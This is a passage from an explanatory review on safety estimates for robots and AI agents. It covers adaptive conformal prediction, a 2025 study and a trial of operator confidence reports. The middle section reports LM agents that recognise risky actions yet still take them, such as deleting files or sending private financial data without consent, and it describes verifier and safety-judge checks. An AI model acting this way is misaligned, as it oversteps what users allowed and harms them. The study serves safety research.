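Adaptive conformal prediction needs no advance description of the change. It adjusts the allowed error rate after every prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

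Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate used for the range at step $t$, $\gamma$ sets how fast the rate adjusts, and $e_t$ is 1 if the range missed the actual value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045, which widens the next range, while a hit raises it by 0.005. These changes balance when one prediction in ten is a miss.

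The long-run error rate therefore approaches the target under any conditions, and Lin and colleagues confirmed this in all their settings. But the guarantee is weak at the start. With these values, the error rate is certain to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.9 points after 1,000, so the guarantee is of little use when a car has just entered an unfamiliar junction. After three misses in a row from the start, the allowed rate falls below zero and the range has to include every possible value, so the monitor can't rule out a collision. Wide ranges also cause false alarms, and Lin and colleagues retrained the predictor during the drive to reduce them.

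Adaptation also depends on learning each outcome quickly. A car can compare its predicted position with its actual one a moment later, but a kitchen robot finds out whether it chose the right bowl only if somebody tells it.

A system can also break the guarantee through its own behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when robots change their safety margins, they move differently, which may change the prediction errors they encounter. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning for a similar reason. Field tests can show that a method tolerates some changes, but success in them does not extend the guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which trains a robot's language model to need less help, reports hardware tests on tasks and surroundings that differed from those in calibration.

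### Agents that recognise a risk and still take it

A good estimate is no use if nothing connects it to the action. Models in the contract experiment had to write down an estimate just before deciding. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested agents that had no such reminder. They ran agents in a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as managing files and sending money, and selected 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. They made three tests from each record:

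- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short, general description, such as an agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter, and answers whether this is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the detailed record of the agent's actions and answers the same question.
- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes only if another model gives its actions the highest safety score.

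The nine models passed 98% to 100% of the knowledge tests, an average of 78% of the identification tests and an average of 13% of the execution tests. The table shows four of them, with the effect of two remedies on the execution test:

| | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
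| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The design exaggerates the gap between the models' scores on the knowledge and identification tests and their scores on the execution test. Every record contained a risky action, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed all the knowledge and identification tests. Tang and colleagues also chose situations in which agents had already behaved riskily, which made low execution scores likely. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents behave riskily in ordinary use.

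Still, the remedies suggest that much of the problem was that the models failed to use knowledge they had. In the eight models tested with both remedies, adding safety instructions to the prompt raised the average pass rate from 14% to 45%. The other remedy uses a verifier, a second copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action before the agent carries it out and sends back a criticism if it finds a risk. The verifier raised the pass rate to 69%. Before the review, another step rewrites the situation in general terms, like those of the knowledge test. In one case, an agent was about to send private financial data. The verifier criticised the range of dates when it worked without the general description, but with the description it objected to sending the data without the user's consent.

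The agents remained about as helpful as they were with safety instructions alone, so the verifier probably didn't score well just by objecting to everything. One round of criticism brought most of the benefit and required only modest extra computation. But even with the best combination, the agents failed to act completely safely in a fifth of the situations.

In this study, which tested models from 2025 or earlier, more capable models did not have a smaller gap between identifying risks and avoiding them (rank correlation −0.06). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before acting, had a similar gap.

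### Showing the estimate to an operator

In many robot teams, a person makes the final decision. Conlon and colleagues refer to earlier trials in which a robot reported its confidence before a task. In one, operators could vary how much of a navigation task the robot did by itself. The reports helped operators judge the robot's ability more accurately and make better choices about when to rely on it. Both performance and trust improved. Conlon and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of these effects, and it doesn't cover reports that were wrong.

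Under the decision rule, a wrong report could lower the team's chance of success. Suppose an operator can steer the robot with an 80% chance of success, and the robot driving itself has only a 60% chance. If the robot reports 90% and the operator believes it, the operator lets it drive, and the team's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points. If the operator would have let the robot drive anyway, the report does no further harm. A report that is too low can also reduce the chance of success, because the operator then takes over tasks that the robot would have done better.

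An operator can learn to discount a robot that is always overconfident, but this is harder if the error changes with the situation. A report made before the task can also go out of date, so Conlon and colleagues planned a further trial in which the robot would update its confidence during the task. They expected this to improve operators' decisions and reduce their workload, although each update takes some of their attention.
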